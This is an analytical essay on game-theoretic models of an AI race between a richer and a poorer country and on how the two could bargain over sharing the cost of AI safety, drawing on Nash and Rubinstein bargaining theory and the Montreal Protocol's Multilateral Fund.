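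The last row shows that more dangerous AI can make everyone safer, because overtaking the leader becomes too risky. Currie points out that this works only if governments know about the danger, and sees this as a reason to make the public more aware of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. In its model, the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out when they decide when to deploy, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The risk has an effect in Currie's model because the follower must add to it to win.

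The directions of these changes are more believable than their sizes. After 140 years of AI use, consumption would have grown about a millionfold, and nobody knows whether people that rich would value their lives as the logarithm implies.

### When the poorer country is also far behind

So far the income gap and the technological gap have been separate. Currie also considers what happens if they are the same thing, so that the leader is richer because its technology is better. The lead is then the number of years of AI use that would raise the follower's income to the leader's:

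Δ = −ln c / g

For a country with 18% of the leader's income, Δ is about 17. Overtaking would cut everyone's chance of survival by about 16%, compared with 1.8% in the earlier race, and the follower would rather accept a 30% loss than take that risk. The richer country can therefore stop at its preferred 40 years, and the chance of survival goes back up to 67%.

The follower's low income makes a close race worse, but it prevents a race when the technological gap is large enough. To be able to stop at 40, the leader needs a head start of about 3.6 over an equally rich follower and about 4.4 over the poorer one. A poorer rival is therefore somewhat harder to deter, but the leader can still do it.

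A lead of 17 works less well if the loser would lose more than about 73% of its consumption, because the follower is then no longer willing to let the leader stop at 40. If the loss is 90%, AI use rises to about 103 and the chance of survival drops to 36%. The result also assumes, as Currie's equation does, that the follower gets no additional growth from the extra years in which it uses AI. If those years did make it richer, and it would otherwise remain at its own lower level, the leader would have to go to about 71 to deter it, with a 49% chance of survival.

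A poorer follower can make the race worse even when income and technology move together. Lower income widens the lead, which discourages the follower, but it also makes the follower's people more willing to risk their lives for higher consumption. The discouragement is usually stronger. When the loser's loss is 90%, the willingness to take risks outweighs it only if the follower's income is less than about 0.9% of the leader's. Ethiopia's income, at about 1.25% of the American level, is above that threshold, and no country that poor is likely to have a frontier developer.

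Currie adds that a very poor country might race just to make the leader use more AI, because some of the growth would reach it anyway. The main example shows a milder version of this conflict. Even if the poorer country knew it would lose, it would want the leader to use AI for about 61 years instead of 40, so it would have reason to object to a slower pace.

Income is a poor guide to the technological gap between the United States and China. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by no more than 14. China is therefore much poorer but only slightly behind, and in that situation lower income makes the race more dangerous. But when the lead is this small, the effect of income is tiny compared with the effect of closeness. With a seven-month lead, the formula gives more than 500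 years of AI use and a chance of survival below 1%. This result is better read as a sign that the formula breaks down for close races than as a forecast.

Other models differ on whether a country that is far behind gives up. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing to victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state with a large lead may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the one behind races for its small chance of overtaking. For hostile rivals that know fairly well what winning requires, the paper's formula implies that a state far behind joins the pause only if it considers a catastrophe more than about four times as bad as victory is good. Much of the difference from Currie's model comes from luck. In Currie's model, the follower knows exactly how much risk it must add to win,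 whereas here it can race, probably lose, and do little damage if it loses.

Catching up may also be less dangerous than it sounds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, so the firm behind adds no danger until it draws level. In the equilibrium with restraint, that firm always races, while the leader may pause. In Currie's model, countries choose only once, so the leader cannot slow down and then respond if its rival gets close.

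### Safety spending that makes losing acceptable

Currie's second model concerns the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work about as well as people. Each country divides its output between consumption, safety and the computing power needed to build AGI. The leader chooses first and the follower sees its choice. Computing power costs the follower 1.6 times as much as it costs the leader, a figure Currie bases on the American advantage over China.

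If the follower races, it must devote slightly more than 1.6 times the leader's share of output to capabilities, which leaves less for consumption and safety. If it gives up, it spends nothing on AI but must accept whatever the leader builds. The leader can therefore discourage it from racing by building faster, which makes racing more expensive, or by spending more on safety, which makes losing less dangerous.

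The amount of safety the leader must offer depends on what the follower could achieve by itself:

survival the leader must offer = (survival if the follower wins − cost of racing) / (1 − b)

The cost of racing is the consumption the follower would give up, converted to the same scale as the chance of survival. Suppose the follower could win with a 60% chance of survival, racing costs the equivalent of 5 percentage points, and the loser of the race would forgo 30% of the value of the future. To keep the follower from racing, the leader must offer a chance of survival of at least (60 − 5) / 0.7, or about 79%. If the follower could reach 70% by itself, the leader would have to offer about 93%. In Currie's baseline no amount of spending can raise survival above 91%, so in this second case the leader would have to build faster as well as more safely.

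In Currie's computed results, the leader usually builds at close to the slowest speed that still deters the follower. Going slower would require so much safety spending that the leader's own consumption would suffer. Spending on safety and capabilities can both be higher than they would be without a rival, but AGI still arrives sooner and the risk is still higher, so a large safety budget doesn't prove that a race is going well.

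The countries in this model differ in the price they pay for compute, not in how rich their people are. A lower income would probably make racing more painful, because people with little to spare would have to give up some of it to pay for chips. This would make a poorer follower easier to deter, whereas in the first model a poorer follower was harder to deter. Currie does not work out which effect would be larger.

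The leader's offer also has to be believable. In the model, the follower sees the leader's spending, but a real government would have to judge a rival's safety work from outside. If it can't tell whether the promised 79% is really 50%, the offer won't stop it from racing.

### What happens when a rival gets more resources

Currie concludes that the United States should not sell chips to China, because cheaper compute would help the follower race. The recommendation fits the models, in which a smaller lead means more danger. But whether more resources make AI development more dangerous depends on what developers do with them.

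*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the chance that AGI proves fatal, and the direction of the effect changes at a critical number of competitors. Below that number, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms, and extra resources can make it safer because firms can put them into both safety and speed. Above it, firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

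They also find that spreading the same total resources over more firms increases both speed and risk. A gift that creates a new competitor, such as helping India to train its own frontier models, could therefore make the race riskier even if no other country's resources changed. The effect of more resources for developers already in the race is uncertain. That result is for the case where every firm gets more resources, so it doesn't show that a one-sided gift from the United States to China would be safe.

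*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines one-sided help. In the paper's model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, but it may also make the system harder to keep safe, to a degree measured by a parameter θ.

For identical developers, a higher compute price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, where α is how strongly safety responds to compute and β is how strongly performance does. Suppose both are 0.5, so that four times as much compute doubles performance. If a developer quadruples its compute for both safety and performance and θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29%, because the extra safety work doesn't offset the added risk from a more powerful system. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 41%. Whether cheaper chips improve safety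 therefore depends on θ, and nobody has a good measurement of it for frontier AI.

A very large subsidy to only one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely, and Jensen and colleagues warn against judging modest subsidies by what very large ones would achieve. They tested these claims numerically over many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that developers gain nothing from better performance except a higher chance of winning.

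When performance makes safety much harder, a modest subsidy usually does more good, or less harm, if it goes to the more productive developer. Helping the less productive one narrows the gap between them, and both then cut corners on safety. This supports Currie's warning about chips. When safety and performance are compatible, and every developer's system could cause a disaster, helping the less productive developer is better. Otherwise it falls further behind and neglects safety to catch up.

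Helping the less cautious competitor can sometimes be the better choice. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, safety improved more when the subsidy went to the developer that saw a disaster as less bad. That developer reacts more strongly to competition, so an advantage relieves the pressure on it, while its more careful rival keeps up its safety standards anyway. A poorer country that values survival less relative to consumption would be in a similar position. The richer country's greater caution therefore does not by itself justify keeping all the resources.

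The kind of help matters as well as the amount. In Currie's first model, extra income for ordinary people in the poorer country makes the race slightly safer, as long as their government does not spend it on chips. But giving safety methods only to the follower gives it more reason to race, because it could win with less danger. In the example with a 60% chance of survival, raising that chance to 65% would increase what the leader must offer from 79% to 86%. The leader would then have to improve its own safety or build faster, and only improving safety would be good for everyone else.

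Compute is the hardest resource to give safely, because the follower can use the same chips for safety research or for a larger model. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for a promised level of safety. The discount would have to be worth more to the developer than the advantage it gave up, and whoever paid for it would need a way to check how the developer used the chips.

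## Two countries bargaining over the cost of safety

Two countries in a race could often both gain from a deal, but usually many different deals would benefit both. The richer country might pay for all of the extra safety, half of it, or only a little more than it would have paid anyway. Bargaining theory offers rules for choosing one division, the best known of which is the Nash bargaining solution.

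### Nash's rule

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in several ways and disagree about which is best. His examples included an employer negotiating with a union and two nations trading. He assumed that both sides are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. If they fail to agree, each gets a known payoff, and this pair of payoffs is called the disagreement point.

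Nash measured payoffs in utility, a number that represents what a person prefers, including which gambles they would take. If you don't mind whether you get a Buick for certain or a coin toss between a Cadillac and nothing, the Buick gives you half as much utility as the Cadillac. Nash then set four requirements for a solution:

- Efficiency: the two sides never settle for an agreement if another would be better for both.
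- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain the same utility.
- Scale invariance: measuring one side's utility in different units does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the two sides would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

Only the Nash bargaining solution meets all four. It maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

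where u is a side's utility from the agreement and d is its utility without one.

The proof begins by choosing units so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No other agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first agreement could produce a product above 1. All the real options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry require a gain of 1 for each side. Removing the added options doesn't change the solution, so the same agreement must solve the real problem.

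In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap possessions. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. This doesn't mean Bill did better, because their utility scales have no common unit.

The rule becomes simpler if the two sides can pay each other and a dollar is worth about the same to each of them whatever the outcome. Utility can then be measured in money. If the total gain from a deal is S and one side gets g of it, the product of their gains is g × (S − g), which is largest when g is half of S. The two sides should therefore choose the project that creates the most total value and use a payment to divide the gain equally.

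### A common fund

The following examples use invented numbers, not a published model. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year. Safety spending of X is worth 2 × b × √X to a country, where b is 4 for the richer country and 2 for the poorer one. The square root means each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The poorer country values safety half as much in total, close to the 51% in the earlier comparison of two countries' willingness to pay.

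Suppose both countries can pay into a common fund. The next dollar in a fund of size X is worth b/√X dollars to a country, so the richer country keeps paying until the fund reaches 16, where 4/√X falls to 1. The poorer country would have stopped at 4, so it pays nothing. The richer country gets a benefit of 32 and pays 16, for a net gain of 16. The poorer country also gains 16.

If the countries acted together, they would keep spending until their combined marginal benefit, (4 + 2)/√X, fell to 1, at X = 36. The total benefit would be 72 and the cost 36, leaving a net benefit of 36, which is 4 more than the 32 they get without a deal. Nash's rule splits the extra 4 equally, raising each country's net benefit from 16 to 18. The richer country pays 30 and receives a benefit of 48, while the poorer pays 6 and receives 24.

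Each country also has a participation constraint, meaning that it must do at least as well inside the agreement as outside it. The poorer country will pay at most 8 and the richer one at most 32, so both will accept any deal in which the poorer country pays between 4 and 8. Nash's rule selects the middle of this range. The economist Rasmusen's intuition for an equal division is that whoever has the larger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. The range is more reliable than the midpoint because it does not depend on Nash's four requirements.

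The poorer country gets a third of the benefit and pays only a sixth of the cost. Its poverty matters only because it makes safety worth less to that country. Its payment is so low because the richer country would have paid 16 anyway. The deal more than doubles safety spending, but the countries' combined gain is only 4, so the deal would not be worth making if negotiation and verification cost more than that.

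### Work in the poorer country's laboratories

Now suppose that the safety work has to happen in the poorer country's laboratories, perhaps because only they have the models that need testing and securing. Without an agreement, the poorer country spends 4 and has 4 left, while the richer country gets a benefit of 16 for free.

The best level of spending for the two countries together is still 36, but the gain from a deal is now 16 instead of 4, and each country gets 8. The richer country pays the poorer one 24, and the poorer country adds 12 of its own. After these payments, the richer country has 24 and the poorer one 12. The richer country's payment is a side payment, which persuades a country to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Any payment between 16 and 32 would leave both countries better off.

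The payment has to depend on the poorer country doing the work. If the richer country gave it 24 with no conditions, the poorer country would still spend only 4 on safety, because the gift doesn't change what the next dollar of safety is worth to it. The poorer country would end up with 28, compared with 12 if it did the work.

Total spending and benefits are the same in both examples. The richer country pays 30 in one and 24 in the other only because the examples differ in what would happen without a deal. Being able to act alone weakens the richer country's bargaining position. If it could order the laboratory work at cost without a treaty, it would buy 16 by itself, the poorer country would stop paying, and the deal would again cost the richer country 30.

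### Threats

Nash's 1950 bargaining theory applies only where neither side can affect the other without the other's consent. Safety spending does not meet this condition, because one country's spending protects the other with or without an agreement. A country can therefore try to get better terms by threatening to spend less on safety if the talks fail.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended the theory to such situations. Each side first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. These commitments determine the disagreement point, and the two sides then divide the gains as before.

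Suppose the richer country could commit to paying nothing into the common fund without a deal. The poorer country would then spend 4 alone and have 4 left, while the richer country would have 16. The gain from a deal would be 16 instead of 4, and the poorer country would have to pay 12 instead of 6. The richer country benefits from the threat because the poorer country now has more to lose, even though the richer country is no better off without a deal than it was before.

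However, the richer country would not carry out this threat unless it had some way to bind itself. If the poorer country had already paid 4, the richer one could add 12 and raise its own benefit from 16 to 32. Its net benefit would then be 20 instead of 16, so it would rather top up the fund. The poorer country can predict this and pay nothing.

In their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that a bargainer can dismiss a threat as bombast unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. They share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often bargainers can commit themselves. A government could try to commit itself by outlawing payment or closing its safety institute, but a frightened legislature could repeal the law, and the government could rebuild the institute, though that would take time.

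The poorer country can make threats too. The table shows how the cost would be divided in each case.

| Example | What happens without a deal | Richer country pays | Poorer country pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Each follows its own interest | 30 | 6 |
| Common fund | Richer country is bound to pay nothing | 24 | 12 |
| Common fund | Both are bound to their best threats | 28 | 8 |
| Laboratory work | Each follows its own interest | 24 | 12 |
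| Laboratory work | Poorer country is bound to do no safety work | 30 | 6 |

The row with two binding threats uses a formula from *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011). The paper shows that the major theories of bargaining with threats all give the same answer when money moves freely between two fully informed players. Each player gets half of the best possible total, and then half of the stronger player's relative advantage is added to the stronger player's share and subtracted from the other's. This advantage is the gap between their payoffs when each tries to come out as far ahead of the other as possible. In the common fund, the poorer country would then pay nothing and the richer one would pay 4, which would leave the richer country with 12 and the poorer with 8. The advantage is therefore 4, so the richer country ends up with 18 + 2 = 20 and the poorer with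 18 − 2 = 16.

So the richer country's best threat is to pay a little rather than nothing. If both countries were bound to pay nothing, neither would have any benefit or advantage, and the division would go back to 18 each.

Kalai and Kalai also give an example that resembles the laboratory work. One player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3. In their solution, the first player gives up the $1 and the second pays the first $2, which leaves both $1 better off.

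Paying for safety could reward countries for neglecting it, as the last row of the table shows. A poorer country that could bind itself to neglect safety would receive 30 instead of 24. The threat isn't credible by itself, because the country would lose its own net benefit of 4 by carrying it out. But a government that expects to negotiate soon may have a reason to look careless, or to put off work it would otherwise pay for.

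### Patience and the cost of waiting

Nash's four requirements don't describe how the two sides negotiate. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes negotiation as alternating offers. One side proposes how to divide a gain, and the other either accepts or makes a counter-offer in the next round. Each round of delay reduces the gain's value to a fraction δ of what it was.

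Each side should accept an offer that is as good as waiting to make its own. Let x be the share that country 1 asks for when it makes the offer, and y the share that country 2 asks for. Then

1 − x = δ₂ × y and 1 − y = δ₁ × x, which give x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If country 1 keeps 95% of the value from one round to the next and country 2 keeps 90%, country 1 gets 69% of the gain when it makes the first offer. The two agree immediately, since both can work out what they would get by waiting.

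Going first stops mattering if the offers follow each other quickly. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain, country 1's share then approaches ρ₂ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ is the rate at which a country discounts the future. Equally patient countries divide the gain equally, as in Nash's rule. If they are not equally patient, the result corresponds to a weighted version of the rule, which maximizes

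(gain₁)^w × (gain₂)^(1 − w)

With money that moves freely, w is simply country 1's share of the gain.

At the discount rates of 1% and 5% a year used in the earlier discussion of impatience, the more patient country gets five-sixths of the gain. If the poorer country is the impatient one, the richer country pays 18.7 for the laboratory work instead of 24. If the richer country is the impatient one, it pays 29.3. A shortage of money or an approaching election may make a government impatient, and it is not obvious which side a difference in patience would favour in talks between the United States and China.

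Small differences can matter even more if each round of talks has a fixed cost instead. In Rubinstein's model, the side with the lower cost gets everything if it makes the first offer, and nearly everything if the other side does. These results make bargaining weights hard to use for prediction. An analyst who can choose w freely can justify any payment from 16 to 32 for the laboratory work, so the choice of w needs independent evidence, such as how much each country loses from delay.

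Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared impatience and the fear that talks will collapse as reasons to settle. As either motive becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, but the disagreement point depends on the motive. It is what each side gets while the talks continue if the motive is impatience, and what each side gets after the talks have failed if the motive is fear of collapse.

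Suppose the poorer country's laboratories do no safety work until the two governments have signed a deal, so neither country benefits while the talks continue. If the governments settle to avoid further delay, and they are equally patient, each country ends up with 18 and the richer one pays 30. If they settle mainly because they fear the talks will collapse, after which the poorer country would go back to spending 4 by itself, the richer country pays 24. A negotiator who considered only what would happen after a collapse could therefore underestimate the payment by 6, a quarter of the 24 they expected.

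A side may also have an outside option, meaning something it can get by leaving the talks. Suppose the richer country could get 20 by leaving and protecting itself another way. A common method treats this 20 as its disagreement payoff and adds half of the gain from a deal. If the poorer country would get 4 alone, the gain is 12, so the richer country ends up with 26 and pays 22. But in the alternating-offers model, if neither country gets anything while the talks continue, the richer country ends up with exactly 20 and pays 28, because threatening to leave secures only what it could get elsewhere. An outside option worth 16 would have no effect, because the richer country would already get 18 by staying.

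Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that this prediction performed well against the common method. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, another laboratory study, used players with unequal discount factors and found that fairness and learning, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome. Its best-fitting model includes a tendency to refuse unequal offers. Governments may not behave like laboratory subjects, but a poorer country might well turn down a humiliating deal even if it would gain a little from it.

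If two countries in an AI race fail to agree, the race continues, so the race is the disagreement point in their bargaining. They may bargain over speed as well as money. In the example based on Currie's model, the race leads to 157 years of AI use, although the richer leader would prefer 40 and the poorer follower 61. Applying Nash's rule to the two countries' expected well-being gives about 53 years, which would raise the chance of survival from 21% to 59%. This calculation is not Currie's, and it assumes that neither country can pay the other and that both keep their word.

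### When a dollar matters more to the poorer country

The examples with a common fund and laboratory work do not account for a dollar usually doing more for people with less money. Suppose two countries with equal populations have incomes of 80 and 13, which is roughly the ratio of American to Chinese income per person. A deal would give them an extra 20 to share. If utility is the logarithm of income, Nash's rule gives about 10.9 to the richer country and 9.1 to the poorer one.

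If each country starts with 10 and 1 is moved from the poorer country to the richer, the richer country's gain in utility rises by 9.4% while the poorer country's falls by only 7.8%, so the product of the two gains rises. The poorer country gets most of its improvement from the first few dollars and would rather accept slightly less than risk losing them, which weakens its bargaining position.

Other rules would divide the 20 differently. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's requirement of independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that their solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. A utilitarian rule would maximize the two countries' total utility. The table shows the division under each rule, with the richer country's share first.

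| Rule | Utility is money | Utility is the logarithm of income |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 and 10 | 10.9 and 9.1 |
| Nash with a weight of 3/4 for the richer country | 15 and 5 | 15.2 and 4.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 10 and 10 | 10.9 and 9.1 |
| Utilitarian | any division | 0 and 20 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same result when utility is money and the countries can pay each other freely, because the most each could gain is then the whole joint gain. They can differ when something limits the payments. Suppose the two countries have settled on 36 of laboratory work, and the richer country's legislature then forbids it to pay more than 24. Nash's rule still gives a payment of 24, since the law rules out only payments that the countries would not have chosen. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the payment falls to about 21.3, because the law halves the most that the poorer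 country could gain. A legislature would therefore have a reason to limit its government's payments if it expected the countries to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

The poorer country gets less because it needs the money more, and many people will think that unfair. The usual reply is that the theory is about what bargainers will do, not what they should do. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, for example, think their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what makes an agreement just. Nash's symmetry requirement likewise reflects equal bargaining skill, not equal need.

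This reply works if the aim is to predict what two governments will agree to, but it is less convincing when someone uses the rule to recommend an agreement. Nash wrote of a "fair bargain", and Kalai and Kalai offer their version to arbitrators as efficient and fair, without trying to describe how real negotiations go. An arbitrator who adopts such a rule chooses to let the poorer side's weakness affect the result, and should have to defend that choice.

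But the utilitarian division leaves the richer country no better off than before, so that country has no reason to sign. An arbitrator who cares about poverty could instead choose a deal within the participation constraints, near the end of the range that is best for the poorer country. The poorer country would then pay a little over 4 into the common fund, or receive a little under 32 for the laboratory work. Climate economists face a similar choice when they decide how to weight gains to rich and poor countries.

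China's lower income per person would probably put it at only a very small disadvantage in bargaining with the United States. If everyone in a country shares its gain equally, population makes no difference to Nash's rule, because multiplying a country's utility by its population only changes the units. The disadvantage depends on how large the gain is compared with the whole economy. At the two countries' current levels of output, even a gain of $10 trillion a year would be divided into about $5.1 trillion for the United States and $4.9 trillion for China. The poorer country's share would be smaller in a deal worth a large part of its total income. Patience, threats and the disagreement point are likely to affect China's share much more than its income per person does.

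### How research on AI uses bargaining theory

Very little research applies Nash's bargaining solution to countries negotiating over AI, and apparently no published model uses it to divide the cost of safety between a richer country and a poorer one. Most formal work on AI races, including Fudenberg and Koh's, is about what rivals do without a binding agreement.

Some papers come close to analysing this kind of bargaining. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether two states would join an AI treaty. A state with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join if it thinks catastrophe is likely enough and doesn't value victory too highly. The analysis assumes a very equal agreement. If the leading state refused those terms, the trailing state could offer concessions. A poorer follower could therefore make a side payment to a richer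 leader, which is the reverse of the payment for laboratory work.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason for the United States and China to promise in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. A country that had already won would no longer have this reason to share. The argument does not include a rule for choosing the shares.

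*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) assumes an equal division. When two participants in the race cooperate, their projects become more valuable, and each gets half of the total increase. If the projects were worth 100 and 20 and cooperation added 20%, each would gain 12. The smaller project would grow by 60% and the larger by only 12%. Nash's rule would give the same division if money could move freely and neither side had a better alternative, but the larger participant might not accept a division that ignored its size.

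Other work applies the theory to AI systems. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses Nash's solution as a standard for AI agents that propose how several parties should divide something. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies the weighted version to a bargain between humans and an AI. As the AI's bargaining weight approaches 1, the agreement approaches the one the AI prefers most among those that humans would still accept. By the same mathematics, a country with nearly all the bargaining power could leave its partner barely better off than with no agreement.

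The closest use of the theory to safety spending involves companies. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that use it. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm, and the fee maximizes

(firm's gain)^(1 − φ) × (provider's gain)^φ

where φ is the provider's bargaining power. Each pair takes the fees in the other negotiations as given, an approach that economists call Nash-in-Nash bargaining. The firms then decide how much safety training to add themselves, and compete for customers.

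Tsoy finds that the provider may spend too little on safety training because it pays for the training before it negotiates and then gets only part of the value. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, φ is 0.5, and the provider's training data are only moderately useful for the firms' own tasks (a parameter value of 0.5). When the firms also do their own safety training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects only about a quarter as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but they don't when each negotiates its access fee separately.

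The model covers ordinary failures such as toxic output and bad advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A government paying for protection against a catastrophe would be in a weaker position than Tsoy's provider, which can refuse access to a firm that won't pay. The government cannot stop a country that won't pay from benefiting, so it has to negotiate the payment before it does the work.

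## How the ozone and climate treaties pay poorer countries to take part

Governments have already negotiated payments to poorer countries under the ozone and climate treaties. The ozone payments have been small and successful. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's United Nations office. Climate payments are far larger, but governments still disagree about whether donors have kept their promises.

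### The Montreal Protocol's terms for developing countries

The main chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries used most of them in the 1980s, but growing use in China and India could have cancelled out much of the benefit of cuts elsewhere.

The negotiators gave easier terms to developing countries that used little of these chemicals. A country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person a year, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's expert panel on technology and economics. (Halons are chemicals for putting out fires.) A country could meet this test when the treaty took effect or at any time until 1999. These "Article 5" countries had to freeze their CFC use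 in 1999, cut it by 50% by 2005 and 85% by 2007, and stop by 2010. Richer countries had to stop by 1996.

Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty faced trade restrictions. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the treaty's rules.

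In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, added a fund, now called the Multilateral Fund, to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying with the treaty. The list of these costs from the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) includes new equipment, patents, training and the early retirement of old machines.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a refrigerator factory needs $900,000 of new equipment to change its coolant, but would have spent $300,000 of that on replacing worn-out machines anyway. The incremental cost of the equipment is $600,000. The new coolant also adds $120,000 to running costs, which the Fund covers for a limited time, bringing the total to $720,000. If a company from a richer country owns a quarter of the factory, the Fund pays only the other 75%, or $540,000. If the factory used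 40 tonnes of the old coolant a year, that comes to $13.50 per kilogram of annual use, which the Fund can compare with the figures for other projects.

The Fund has also paid countries to close chemical plants. In 1999 it agreed to give India $82 million to stop producing CFCs. India was producing 22,588 tonnes a year, so the payment came to about $3.60 per kilogram of annual production. India received the money in instalments, and inspectors checked that production was falling on schedule.

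### Who pays into the Fund

Donors refill the Fund every three years. The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars, using TEAP's figures up to 2026 and the Ozone Secretariat's for the agreement reached in November 2026. The total budget includes interest and money carried over from earlier periods, so adding up the budgets would count some money twice.

| Period | New contributions | Total budget |
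|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | 240 | 240 |
| 1994–96 | 455 | 510 |
| 1997–99 | 466 | 540 |
| 2000–02 | 440 | 476 |
| 2003–05 | 474 | 573 |
| 2006–08 | 400 | 470 |
| 2009–11 | 400 | 490 |
| 2012–14 | 400 | 450 |
| 2015–17 | 438 | 508 |
| 2018–20 | 500 | 540 |
| 2021–23 | 475 | 540 |
| 2024–26 | 526 | 965 |
| 2027–29 | 360 | 695 |

Donors to the Multilateral Fund first promised $160 million for 1991–93, and up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol. The extra money was in effect a payment to get China and India to join, which they did in 1991 and 1992 respectively. The Fund itself lists only $160 million for the period.

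Each donor's share is based on the United Nations budget scale, which mainly reflects national income. No donor pays more than 22%. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* sets the shares for 2024–26 at 22% for the United States, 13.6% for Japan, 10.4% for Germany and 7.4% for Britain. Most of these shares are about 1.7 times the country's share on the United Nations scale, because Article 5 countries pay nothing. The United States pays $38.5 million a year, or about 11 cents per person.

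The Multilateral Fund has given $4.5 billion to 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its latest count in *Pioneering environmental change*. That averages about $425,000 per project. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the committee that approves the projects, so the donors cannot set the terms alone.

Donors have not always paid on time. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, a note from the Fund's early years, put unpaid contributions at 22% of the total for 1991–96, though more than half of that was for 1996. For 2027–29, donors agreed on $695 million, although AllAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report from the negotiations, put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. New contributions are the lowest since the Fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. But nearly half the budget is money that the Fund had not yet spent,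 so a lack of money may not be what has held back its recent work.

### Why a gift with no conditions may change nothing

Two results in economics suggest that giving developing countries the same money to spend as they wished might not have increased protection of the ozone layer. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) shows that moving income between two contributors to a public good can leave the total contributed unchanged. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the limits of this result.

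Suppose a richer country has an income of 90 and a poorer one 60. Each divides its income between its own consumption and a shared safety fund, and its well-being is the logarithm of its consumption plus the logarithm of the fund's size. Each does best by contributing until its consumption equals the size of the fund. The richer country then gives 40 and the poorer one 10, so the fund is 50 and both countries consume 50.

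Now the richer country gives the poorer one 10 with no conditions. Their incomes become 80 and 70. The richer country cuts its contribution to 30, and the poorer one raises its contribution to 20. The fund is still 50 and each country still consumes 50, so the gift has only shifted 10 of the contributions from the richer country to the poorer one.

If the poorer country contributes nothing, an unconditional gift from the richer country can shrink the fund. If the two countries have incomes of 120 and 30, the richer one pays for the whole fund of 60. After it gives the poorer country 10, the poorer country still contributes nothing, and the fund falls to 55 because its only contributor has less money.

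A conditional offer can improve on this. In the first example, the richer country could promise to raise its contribution from 40 to 52.5 only if the poorer one raises its own from 10 to 22.5. The fund would then grow to 75, and both countries would be better off. The richer country would still gain if it also paid the poorer one about 4 for agreeing.

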